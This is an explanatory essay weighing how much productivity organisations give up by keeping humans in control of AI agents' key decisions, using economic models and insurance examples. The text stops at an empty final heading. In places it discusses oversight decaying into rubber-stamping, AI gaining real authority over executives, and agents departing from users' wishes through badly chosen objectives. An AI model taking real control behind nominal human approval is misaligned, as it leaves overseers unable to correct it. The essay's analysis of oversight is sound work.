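# Can organisations keep humans in control of key decisions and still capture most of AI's productivity gains?

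## What supervised automation is compared with

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work that people in offices do at a screen, and an organisation that adopts AI agents has to decide how much decision-making to hand over along with the work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "agent" for a program that works through a task for someone else, planning the steps itself and using whatever software it has access to. An organisation can let agents act alone, or it can keep people in charge of the decisions that matter. Keeping people in charge takes their time, which uses up some of what AI saves. People disagree about how much, partly because they mean different things by the saving.

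Full automation means that AI does a piece of work from start to finish and acts on the result without any human decision. Under supervised automation, AI does most of the work, but people keep the power to approve, change or stop it.

### One claim, handled three ways

When a household claims on its insurance for food that spoiled during a power cut, a claims handler in an office without AI reads the claim, checks that the policy covers spoiled food, looks up whether there was a storm, considers the chance of fraud, works out the payment and authorises it. The work is simple, but it could take four days or more at Allianz's Australian business because staff were busy with more serious damage after a storm, according to the insurer's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*.

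Since July 2025, seven AI agents have done most of this work there. One plans the job and another monitors data security. Others check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarises the findings for an employee, who decides whether to pay. This is supervised automation. The agents take less than five minutes to get a claim to the employee, and Allianz reports that processing and settlement now take 80% less time. The company's figure measures how long the customer waits, but the present question depends on how much of an employee's time each claim still takes.

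The same insurer goes further with pet insurance in Germany. Software reads the invoices that customers upload, and AI models check them against the policy. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in 2025 the system handled 49.7% of claims fully automatically, with no human involvement, and that simple claims were paid within hours. The system sends uncertain cases to people.

Writers on technology and work often distinguish automation, in which a machine does a task in a person's place, from augmentation, in which it makes the person better at the task. Shao and colleagues at Stanford place both on a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3 person and agent work as equals and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent cannot complete the task without human input,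 and at H5 it cannot function unless a person is involved throughout. H1 and H2 suit automation, and H3 to H5 suit augmentation. The researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which level their own tasks called for, and had 52 AI experts rate what was feasible. H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 47 of the occupations. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the 844 tasks. The ratings date from the first half of 2025, so the experts were judging much weaker agents than today's.

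The scale measures how much human involvement a task needs for a good result, not who has the right to decide. The agents that process spoiled-food claims might well rate H1 or H2, but Allianz would still want to have a person decide on the payment. Often, in supervised automation as defined above, the AI could finish the job but the organisation has its own reasons for not letting it.

### Key decisions and three forms of control

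Those reasons are strongest for key decisions, meaning choices whose consequences are large or hard to reverse, or for which someone bears legal or moral responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the first two of these properties, which it calls criticality and reversibility. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, but sending the email to an outsider or deleting the database is not. The framework also lists verifiability, which is how easily someone can check the outcome. Verifiability affects how much effort supervision takes, but it does not make a decision a key one, and some of the gravest decisions are among the hardest to check.

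The insurer Allianz has described coverage and payouts as critical decisions that skilled professionals must make, but probably only some of these decisions are key. Mistakenly paying 250 Australian dollars for spoiled food does little harm, while mistakenly refusing a claim leaves a customer without money the insurer owes. In its later account of the spoiled-food system, Allianz singled out possible rejections as the cases that go to experienced handlers. How much productivity an organisation gives up to keep humans in control depends heavily on how many decisions it counts as key.

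People can exercise that control before or after the AI acts. In the strictest form, a person approves each action, as when an employee confirms every payout. Under approval by exception, the AI acts alone and a person decides only the cases referred to them, as with the pet claims. In an audit, people examine the results afterwards. Allianz also does some of this, using dashboards that compare the AI's output with what happened to the claims.

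The human time these forms require grows at different rates. If claims double, approving each one takes twice the time. Approval by exception takes twice the time only if the exceptions also double, and auditing a fixed sample takes no more time than before. But approval by exception relies on someone, or more often software, to pick out the exceptions, and a claim that the AI gets wrong with full confidence may never reach a person. An audit finds the mistake after the money has been paid, but it can prevent the next one, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats such work as a separate layer of oversight. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while a system designer watches many reports for signs that the model is getting worse and needs retraining.

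### Formal and real control

An employee who clicks "approve" on every claim has the right to decide, but whether they actually control the decisions depends on what they know about the claims. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws this distinction for human hierarchies. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. A boss can have formal authority without real authority when a subordinate is better informed.

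Their model is simple enough to state. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent proposes one. With probability *E* the principal learns what the projects are worth, at a cost in effort that rises with *E*; the agent learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. An uninformed one accepts whatever the agent proposes, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how well the agent's preferences fit hers. Her expected payoff is

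*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − the cost of becoming informed.

Suppose a claims manager has time to examine one claim in five properly, and an AI always has a recommendation ready (*E* = 0.2 and *e* = 1). The manager signs off on every claim but makes the decision on only a fifth of them. If the AI's recommendations are worth 95% as much to the firm as the best choice, the firm still gets 96% of the possible value before counting the manager's effort. If they are worth 50% as much, it gets 60%.

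In the model, rubber-stamping is sensible for a boss who does not know enough to choose better, so it need not be a sign of laziness. It does little damage as long as the recommendations are good, so nobody may notice when they stop being good. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and AI can bring both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that oversight of an agent depends on a reviewer who can keep up with the pace and volume of its decisions and make sense of them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction to AI that lists the options and frames the trade-offs between them, and argues that such a system can gain real authority even though managers still give final approval. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for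 preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

The theory applies only partly to AI. Economists built it for agents who pursue their own advantage under a contract, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that accounts of delegation designed for people fit software only imperfectly. One of the two main benefits Aghion and Tirole find in handing over formal authority is that it encourages the subordinate to show initiative, and software hardly needs that encouragement. Most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda either, as Tomašev and colleagues remark, though a system trained towards a badly chosen objective can still depart from its user's wishes. Even so, α still clearly measures how good the recommendations are for the organisation, whatever makes them good or bad. Real control can then mean the ability to notice a bad decision and change it. Only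 that ability can improve a decision, and any fair estimate of the cost of supervision has to include the time it takes.

### The share of the gain kept

Let *h* be the cost of having a person handle a claim, *a* the cost of having AI do it, and *v* the cost of supervising the AI. Full automation saves *h* − *a* on each claim, and supervised automation saves *h* − *a* − *v*. Dividing the second saving by the first gives the share of the gain kept:

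share kept = 1 − *v* / (*h* − *a*).

With *h* = 100, *a* = 5 and *v* = 10, full automation saves 95 and supervised automation saves 85, so the organisation keeps about 89% of the gain. Even if the AI were free, the share would rise only to 90%. The share depends almost entirely on *v*, which can only be found by measuring it in real workplaces. If *v* rose to 95, supervised automation would save nothing.

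The formula assumes that the work is equally good under both arrangements, which the checking rule below relaxes. It also assumes that the number of claims is fixed, which leaves out a good deal.

### The throughput ceiling

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about the speed of computers that applies equally well to offices. If one part of a job gets faster and the rest does not, the rest limits the speed of the whole. When a share *f* of the time goes to a stage that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

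1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster, and however large *s* gets, this never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works an example for hardware design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of only 1.235, and infinitely fast writing would bring 1.25.

If a claim in the claims office used to take an hour of a handler's time and supervision still takes six minutes, output per human hour can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. Full automation has no such limit because no human time goes into each claim. Output then depends on computing power and the number of claims. In the table, *h* = 100 and *a* = 5 as before, and the cost of supervision is human time at the old rate of pay.

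| Supervision cost per claim | Share of the gain kept | Highest output per human hour (manual work = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 2 |
| 20 | 79% | 5 |
| 10 | 89% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 99% | 100 |

Cutting supervision from 10 to 1 adds about nine percentage points to the share of the saving and multiplies the ceiling on output by ten. Supervised automation can therefore keep most of the cost savings but not most of the growth in output. People sometimes disagree about how much human control reduces the gains only because some are measuring cost savings and others are measuring output.

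Which column matters depends on the work. An insurer cannot settle more claims than its customers file, so in an ordinary month it will care mainly about cost, but after a storm or when the business is growing, it will care about volume. The American home insurer Hippo designed its new AI claims workflow to handle 30–35% more claims with its present staff, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026). This design target is far below any ceiling in the table. The ceiling could matter much more in software or research, where there is nearly always more work worth doing.

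*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers one explanation for why some human time would still be needed as AI improves. People have to tell an agent what they want, divide the job into manageable pieces, check the output and correct mistakes. In Liang's model, the effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the size of the job. Better agents reduce the effort per unit of work, but unless every component falls to zero, doubling the work still doubles the human effort. In one simulation, human effort per decision fell from 1.05 units to 0.06 as the agent went from guessing none of the user's wishes to guessing 99% of them, and most of the remaining effort was a fixed amount of checking. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is built into the model's assumptions. Those assumptions fail where a machine can do the checking, as with code that has good tests, or where an agent learns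 as it goes. The model therefore explains how a limit on productivity gains could persist, but it isn't evidence that the limit will persist.

The ceiling is also higher than the table suggests if other work can substitute for the human part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit for research. With human labour *L*, a share α of tasks open to AI (a different α from the one above) and unlimited computing power, capacity cannot exceed *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ, below 1 in this model, measures how readily one task can substitute for another. If nine tenths of tasks are open to AI and no substitution is possible, the limit is ten times what people could do alone, as in Amdahl's formula. With σ = 0.5, it is a hundred times. An office can substitute in this sense by redesigning its forms so that fewer claims raise awkward questions, but it has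 much less room to do so if the law requires a person to sign each refusal.

### When a review pays

Both measures so far treat supervision as a pure cost. Of course, the point of supervision is to catch mistakes, and mistakes cost money too. A review pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss per error > cost of the review.

Suppose that the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. A review then saves $70 on average, well above its cost of $20. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the same review saves only $7, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.57%, or one case in 175. At 0.2%, review would still be worthwhile if an error cost more than about $14,300, which is why the case for human review lasts longest for key decisions as models improve. The loss in the formula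 should include losses to customers and other outsiders, though a firm may leave these out of its own calculations.

The rule also corrects the share of the gain kept. With *h* = $100 and *a* = $5 again, *h* now includes the cost of human errors, and losses from AI errors are added to the cost of automation. At an error rate of 2%, full automation costs $5 plus $100 in expected losses, which is more than the manual process. Adding the $20 review brings the total to $55, including $30 in losses from errors the review misses. Supervision is then the only way to gain anything, so control does not reduce the benefit. At 0.2%, full automation costs $15 and supervised automation $28, so the organisation gives up $13 a case for control and keeps 85% of the gain from full automation. Control therefore reduces the gain only when the AI makes so few errors that the review costs more than the losses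 it prevents.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), however, models the chance of catching an error as dependent on how long the reviewer spends. In the model, each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before, and some errors escape however long the review lasts. Missed errors come back as complaints, corrections and repairs, often for the same team. The human time needed for an AI-assisted case is therefore review time plus expected rework time. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if that total is less than the time the manual process takes, which a fast first draft does not guarantee. The model also implies that busy reviewers will rationally let more cases through unchecked and look less closely at the rest, so scrutiny falls when the queue is longest.

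Averages can also mislead because, in Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the waiting time depends on how widely the time per case varies as well as on its mean. If one case arrives every two hours on average and handling it by hand always takes one hour, cases wait half an hour on average before anyone starts on them. AI might then cut the work to a 12-minute review, with one case in twenty coming back and taking another ten hours to fix. The average human time per case would fall from 60 minutes to 42, but the average wait would rise to about two hours, which a firm tracking only handling time would miss.

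### What agents can do in late 2026

Full automation is not yet possible for much work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it expects of people. The best models scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" do these jobs. Newer models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's general index of capability, also fell short of the employee standard, as Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test made up of 240 real freelance jobs in 23 fields. By July 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of them, up from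 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models do far better on text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) estimate that the success rate at minimally sufficient quality was above 70% by the third quarter of 2025, and they expect 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend holds. One insurer already fully automates half of its pet claims, but for most larger pieces of work full automation is still a hypothetical benchmark. For that work, nobody has yet observed the gain from full automation, which is needed to calculate the share that supervised automation keeps.

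## The case that organisations can keep control and most of the gain

Because there is so little full automation to observe, people who think human control sacrifices little of AI's productivity gains argue from economic models and the history of other technologies. Some expect a small loss. Others go further and argue that a firm interested only in profit would often keep people in the work anyway, so an organisation gives up nothing by keeping control.

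### The last few points of accuracy

The bolder claim draws its most detailed support from a model of how far a firm should automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a matter of degree. Their firm has a task that consists of many small classifications, such as deciding whether a scan is normal and, if it isn't, which disease it shows. The firm chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for, and people do whatever the system can't. The total cost is

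*W* · [δ(1 − *r*) + (1 − δ)] + κ.

Here *W* is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, δ is the share of their time spent on work that AI could in principle do, *r* is the fraction of that work the system actually does, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. A more accurate system raises both *r* and κ. At *r* = 1, people do none of the work that AI could do.

To get from accuracy to *r*, the model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A biologist who has to pick one species out of 500 faces more uncertainty than an inspector who decides whether a part is defective. The AI narrows down the possibilities and a person settles the rest. Li and colleagues assume that the person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty still to be settled, citing experiments since the 1950s in which people took longer to choose as the entropy of the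 choice rose. This gives

*r* = (*H*task − *H*AI) / (*H*task − *H*req),

where *H*task is the uncertainty at the start, *H*AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and *H*req is what remains when a typical employee has finished, since employees make mistakes too.

To estimate the costs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model (trained it further for a particular job) in 80 settings that varied the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model, then fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, a small system that sorts images into two categories replaces 80.4% of the human work. A system with 20 times as many parameters, four times the data and five times the training steps replaces 91.1%. Training computation grows with model size times steps, so the firm pays for about 100 times as much computation to replace less than 11 percentage points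 more of the work. The same increase helps far more with 500 categories, raising the share replaced from 35.1% to 75.1%, but a quarter of the work still remains.

Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year on people who look for defective parts. A smaller AI system could do four-fifths of this work, and a larger one would save the factory $10,700 a year more. If the larger system's extra cost is higher than that, the factory does best to buy the smaller one and keep people for the rest. It would gain less from full automation, so partial automation captures more than 100% of that gain. Li and colleagues conclude that firms will often settle on partial automation in the long run.

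They calibrated the model on 420 tasks in the American economy that depend partly on eyesight. To find out how accurately each task must be done, they asked 3,778 people in late 2023 how often employees make mistakes. These respondents, whom the paper calls domain experts, were members of an online survey panel who had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o model estimated how many subtasks and categories each task has, and five researchers checked its answers. When every firm has to build its own systems, automation saves more than it costs to develop for only 10.8% of this visual work, measured by wages (8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation). Martin Fleming, one of the researchers, told a conference that "partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks", as Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's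 Workforce*.

### Shared systems and falling costs

Full automation overtakes partial automation once firms share a system. If a hundred factories have the same inspection job, the larger system is worth a combined $1.07 million a year to them and has to be developed only once. Li and colleagues find that a single system for each narrow industry group would make 96.7% of the visual work worth automating. With one system for the whole economy, which they regard as an upper bound, the figure is 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points from full automation. But the firm-level result depends on each firm paying for its own development, which firms that rent a general-purpose model from one of a few developers don't do. Li and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that very large models would trivially reach full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity. They left such models out because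 most industrial jobs of this kind need only a small one.

Accuracy is getting cheaper as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the factory's larger system costs an extra $50,000 a year today, the factory should refuse it. After one year at that pace, the extra cost would be under $4,000, and the factory should accept. The target in the model stays fixed at the accuracy of ordinary employees, so if costs keep falling, full automation will eventually become the cheapest choice for any firm large enough to use the system at all.

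Defenders of partial automation can fairly reply that a firm pays for more than a benchmark score. It also needs engineers, data about its own work and new procedures, and the cost of these may not fall 13-fold a year. Neil Thompson, another of the researchers, calls this the "last mile problem". A firm may also want key decisions to be more accurate than those its employees make now, and the last few points of accuracy needed to reach that higher standard would again be expensive. The model leaves this out because it includes only savings in labour, not the value of doing the work better than people do.

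Leaving a small share of the work to people also need not reduce the gains much. Where partial automation remained the best choice at the level of industry groups, the systems replaced 93.4% of the visual work on average. By Amdahl's formula, the 6.6% that people still do would limit output from that part of the job to about 15 times the manual level, which would be enough for many organisations.

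### Whether the remaining work includes the decisions

A harder problem for this argument is that the people who remain may not be in control of anything important. In the model, how much work people keep depends on the complexity of the task, regardless of the stakes. Li and colleagues look most closely at airport security screeners and zoologists. Almost all of the screeners' visual work, including searching X-ray images for dangerous objects and watching for wanted people, is worth automating fully at the level of the industry group, because it involves few categories. Zoologists keep more than half of their visual work because they have to tell about 250 species apart. Yet missing a bomb is plainly a graver mistake than miscounting animals. If an airport wants a person to decide which bags are safe, the model gives no reason to think it can do so at no extra cost.

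The work left to people may not be the skilled part. Krass describes research by David Autor and Thompson on two jobs that computers changed over the past 40 years. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks were left with the counting and weighing. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, a newsletter from a company that sells assessments of jobs, cites an analysis by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that AI could plan and sell holidays and leave travel agents to print the tickets. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) argues that a firm may also give AI the steps that people do better, when those steps fall within a chain of AI work.

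When people keep the difficult cases, those cases may take up more time than their number suggests. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that success on routine cases reveals little about how much work the exceptions take, and proposes measuring the share of the original labour that went into them. For example, an insurer's system might refer 10% of claims to people. If those claims used to take up 40% of the handlers' time, automating the rest saves only 60% of it.

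The model also includes no time for checking. The person chooses only from the AI's shortlist, so if the AI has wrongly ruled out the right answer, the person can't find it without going back over work that is counted as finished in the model.

An organisation can answer all this by deciding which choices people will make. It already employs people for the remaining work, and in most jobs key decisions are a small part of the total, so reserving them for people may well sacrifice little of the productivity gain. This is a fair answer, but it supports only the more modest claim.

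### Time for the tasks people keep

A second argument is that automation can improve the quality of the work people still do. It builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's theory, one bad step can spoil the whole product, so the qualities of the steps multiply rather than add. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

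*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economics of AI and employment, sets out the algebra. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds *a* to its quality. With the hours spread evenly, output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If machines of quality θ take over *k* of the tasks, output becomes

θ^*k* · (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

Suppose a worker has four tasks and an eight-hour day, and spending two hours on a task produces quality 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines take over two tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality and raises output to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the machines were only half as good, output would still be 1, the same as before. If machines of quality 1 did all four tasks, output would also be 1. In this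 example, full automation beats the best mix of person and machine only when machine quality exceeds 4, the quality a person reaches by spending the whole day on one task.

Counting costs changes the comparison, because full automation also saves the worker's wage. Suppose each unit of output is worth $400, the worker costs $300 a day and a machine costs $10 a day for each task.

| Arrangement | Output | Value | Cost | Profit |
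|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker does all four tasks | 1 | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Machines do two; the worker's quality doubles on the others | 4 | $1,600 | $320 | $1,280 |
| Machines do two; the worker's quality rises 10% on the others | 1.21 | $484 | $320 | $164 |
| Machines do all four | 1 | $400 | $40 | $360 |

The argument therefore depends on how much the extra time helps. At these prices, full automation is more profitable unless doubling the time raises the quality of each remaining task by about 30%. A claims handler who spends twice as long on a simple claim for spoiled food probably won't decide it any better. Gans's examples in *The Last Ten Per Cent* are more promising: a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, a radiologist who can concentrate on the harder part of a diagnosis, and a lawyer with more time for strategy. Several of these are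 key decisions, so the focus mechanism may be strongest where organisations most want control.

It also matters whether one excellent piece of work is worth several ordinary ones. Four sets of machines would cost $160 a day and produce four units, for a profit of $1,440, which is more than the best result with a worker. An insurer with a backlog of simple claims might well prefer the four sets, but four ordinary diagnoses are no substitute for one good one to a patient. An employer also may not leave the freed time with the worker. Gans acknowledges that lawyers who lose 90% of their tasks to AI might simply have less to do, so that firms need fewer of them.

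The arrangement could also end abruptly. In the example, automating a third task saves no wages, but automating the fourth saves $300 a day. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate when few human tasks remain. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when machines improve smoothly. A worker's judgement can therefore become more valuable each year until a machine can replace it.

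Tasks that depend on one another can also limit the gain from partial automation. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, considers jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks then adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. Anthropic's estimates, as The Scaffold reports them, also fall when tasks are complements. AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if tasks were separable, but only 0.7 to 0.9 points if they substitute poorly for one another. These lower figures come from an assumption about substitution and don't measure the effect of human control, but they do show that the dependence between tasks that makes human attention valuable can also make it a bottleneck.

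### Better tools and human judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, suggest that better AI could even make full automation less attractive. They distinguish carrying out work from two kinds of judgement: noticing that something could be improved, and knowing what to do in a given situation. AI tools make work easier to carry out, so each good judgement yields more. An automated system relies on judgement that someone built into it beforehand, so it will miss some of what a person on the spot would notice.

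Small losses of this kind compound. If a designer has a 90% chance of spotting another improvement after each one, and stops on failing to find one, the designer will make nine improvements on average. A system whose chance is a tenth lower, at 81%, will make only about 4.3. Ignoring any discount for delay, the system would need to gain more than twice as much from each improvement to gain more overall.

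The conclusion follows from the assumption that a machine's judgement can at best equal a person's and stays fixed during the task. That fitted much older software, but agents now plan their own steps and can change course when something fails. If the advances that improve the tools also improve the machine's judgement, the 81% rises towards 90% or beyond, and the advantage of keeping the designer disappears. Human judgement probably keeps its advantage longest where the organisation's aims are unsettled or hard to write down, since a system can't apply a preference that nobody has expressed.

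### Control as part of the job

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed economies and remained tools. Before the Industrial Revolution, most work was manual. As machines took over the physical effort, people moved to operating and monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift in office work, with a growing share of jobs consisting of directing AI systems and keeping them under control. On this view, supervisors' wages are an ordinary production cost, as machine operators' wages were, and factories with operators still produced far more than workshops without machines.

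They use "control" to mean much more than approving each action. It includes audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. Much of this work need not grow in proportion to output. They also think businesses have their own reasons to pay for it, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using.

Their account of where value comes from supports the same conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, Narayanan separates inventing new AI capabilities from making useful products and from spreading them through the economy. He stresses the big gap between models and products. If organisations spend years fitting AI to their work, the minutes people spend on approvals may have little effect on how fast the gains arrive. This is Amdahl's argument again, with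 adoption as the slow stage. It is more persuasive for the next few years than for later, because approvals could become the slow stage once organisations have adapted.

The historical comparison also has a weakness. A machine operator could usually see when a loom had jammed, but a manager may not be able to tell when an AI's advice is bad, and the capacity to check it could become scarce. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, those executives would hold formal authority but the AI would hold real authority. An executive who sets the company's aims and can tell when the advice departs from them would still have some real control, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about jobs doesn't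 show that executives will be able to do this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more broadly that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large to compare with those of earlier technologies.

### Doing new things

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson questions whether full automation is the right goal. In his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, he imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their day. They would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing new things, and Brynjolfsson argues that AI that extends what people can do will create more value than AI that imitates them. He also warns that imitation weakens workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth. In 2026 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon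 Johnson made a related case for "pro-worker" AI, tools that make human expertise more useful and create new tasks for people.

If they are right, the share of the gain kept understates the case for human involvement, because it leaves out work that nobody did before. But autonomous systems can also do new things, so the value of novelty isn't by itself a reason to keep people in charge. Brynjolfsson also thinks that firms have too strong an incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that control costs a firm nothing, since the benefits he describes go largely to workers and society, while the firm that keeps people in the work pays their wages.

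## The case that human control gives up a large and growing share

If AI has to stop whenever it reaches something a person must do or approve, keeping people in the work delays the AI as well as taking up their time. People who expect human control to give up much of AI's productivity gains think the share lost to these delays will grow as AI gets better at working on its own.

### What an extra check costs

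Demirer and colleagues work this out for a single job, which they treat as a sequence of steps that must all succeed. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also carry out several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the output of the last one. If that check takes time *t* and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ, the chain takes

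*t* / (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ)

of human time on average, because the worker reruns the whole chain until its output passes.

Suppose a market report takes three steps: fetching the data, analysing it and writing up the results. AI has the same chance *q* of getting each step right, the time it takes is negligible, and every check takes ten minutes. Checking only at the end takes 10/*q*³ minutes per finished report on average. Checking after every step takes 30/*q*, since a failure at one step no longer means redoing the steps before it.

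| AI's success rate per step | One final check (minutes) | A check after each step (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 60 |
| 70% | 29 | 43 |
| 95% | 12 | 32 |
| 99% | 10 | 30 |

The two arrangements take the same time at a success rate of about 58%. Below that, frequent checks save time by catching mistakes early. Above it, better AI reduces the time both take, but the extra checks add proportionally more, until with perfect AI three checks take three times as long as one. The gap widens with longer jobs. For a ten-step job at 99% success per step, a single final check takes 11 minutes and ten checks take 101. An organisation that insists on approving every step therefore gives up more of the possible saving as agents become able to handle longer jobs.

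The model compares two kinds of supervision, since even the arrangement with less checking keeps a person at the end. With no check, AI that succeeds 95% of the time at each step would deliver a faulty report about one time in seven. The model is therefore a much better argument against checking every step than against checking at all.

It also assumes that a final check takes no longer when AI has done more of the work. Demirer and colleagues say that verifying a data scientist's report takes the same effort whether AI ran the analysis or only wrote the draft. That seems doubtful, because a reader can't tell from a well-written report whether the analysis used the right data. They acknowledge in a footnote that checking time could grow with the length of the chain, but argue that chaining is still worthwhile if the added checking takes less time than handling the extra step separately. In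 the three-step example at 95%, the final check could take up to 27 minutes before separate checks became quicker overall. That is a wide margin, but an auditor who has to reconstruct every step could easily exceed it.

### Doing a step and approving it

Keeping a person on one step can add much more time to a job than the step itself takes. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, with units of time read as minutes, a person needs 25 minutes for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking one attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third. But Demirer and colleagues show that giving all three to AI takes the least time, even though AI usually fails at the second.

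| Arrangement | Average human time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| A person does all three steps | 39.0 |
| A person does the first two; AI does the third and a person checks it | 35.4 |
| AI does all three; a person checks the second and the third | 16.7 |
| AI does all three; a person checks only the third | 15.6 |

The full chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, but each failure adds only a four-minute check. If the organisation requires a person to do the six-minute second step, the total time rises by almost 20 minutes, because the 25-minute first step can then no longer be part of a chain.

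The paper compares the second and fourth rows, but the third, which follows from the same formula, matters more to an organisation that wants control. In that row, a person approves the second step before work continues, and the approval adds only about a minute. So the example gives a strong reason to stop doing the step by hand but hardly any reason to stop approving it.

The time lost to approval doesn't stay that small. Demirer and colleagues also model a job made up of just the last two steps above as AI improves. They set AI's success rate at α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one, where α is the general quality of the technology. When α is about 0.92, doing the hard step by hand takes no longer than chaining the two, a little over ten minutes. At 0.99, chaining takes 4.5 minutes, approving each step takes 7.9, and doing the hard step by hand still takes 10.0. A firm that measured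 the time lost to doing the hard step by hand at 0.92 would have found none, and if it kept working that way, it would have missed almost all the benefit of the next improvement. This is the best support in the model for the claim that the loss grows.

How much time a human decision adds also depends on where it comes in the job. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are consecutive, AI can chain them, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A decision that the law reserves for a person would have a similar effect to a step that AI can't do. In the middle of a job it would split a chain, but at the end it could take the place of a check that someone has to make anyway.

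The model counts only time, though. Its checks catch every error, and a failed attempt only has to be repeated. If an agent sends a payment or deletes a database partway through a chain, a check at the end comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Evidence from real workflows

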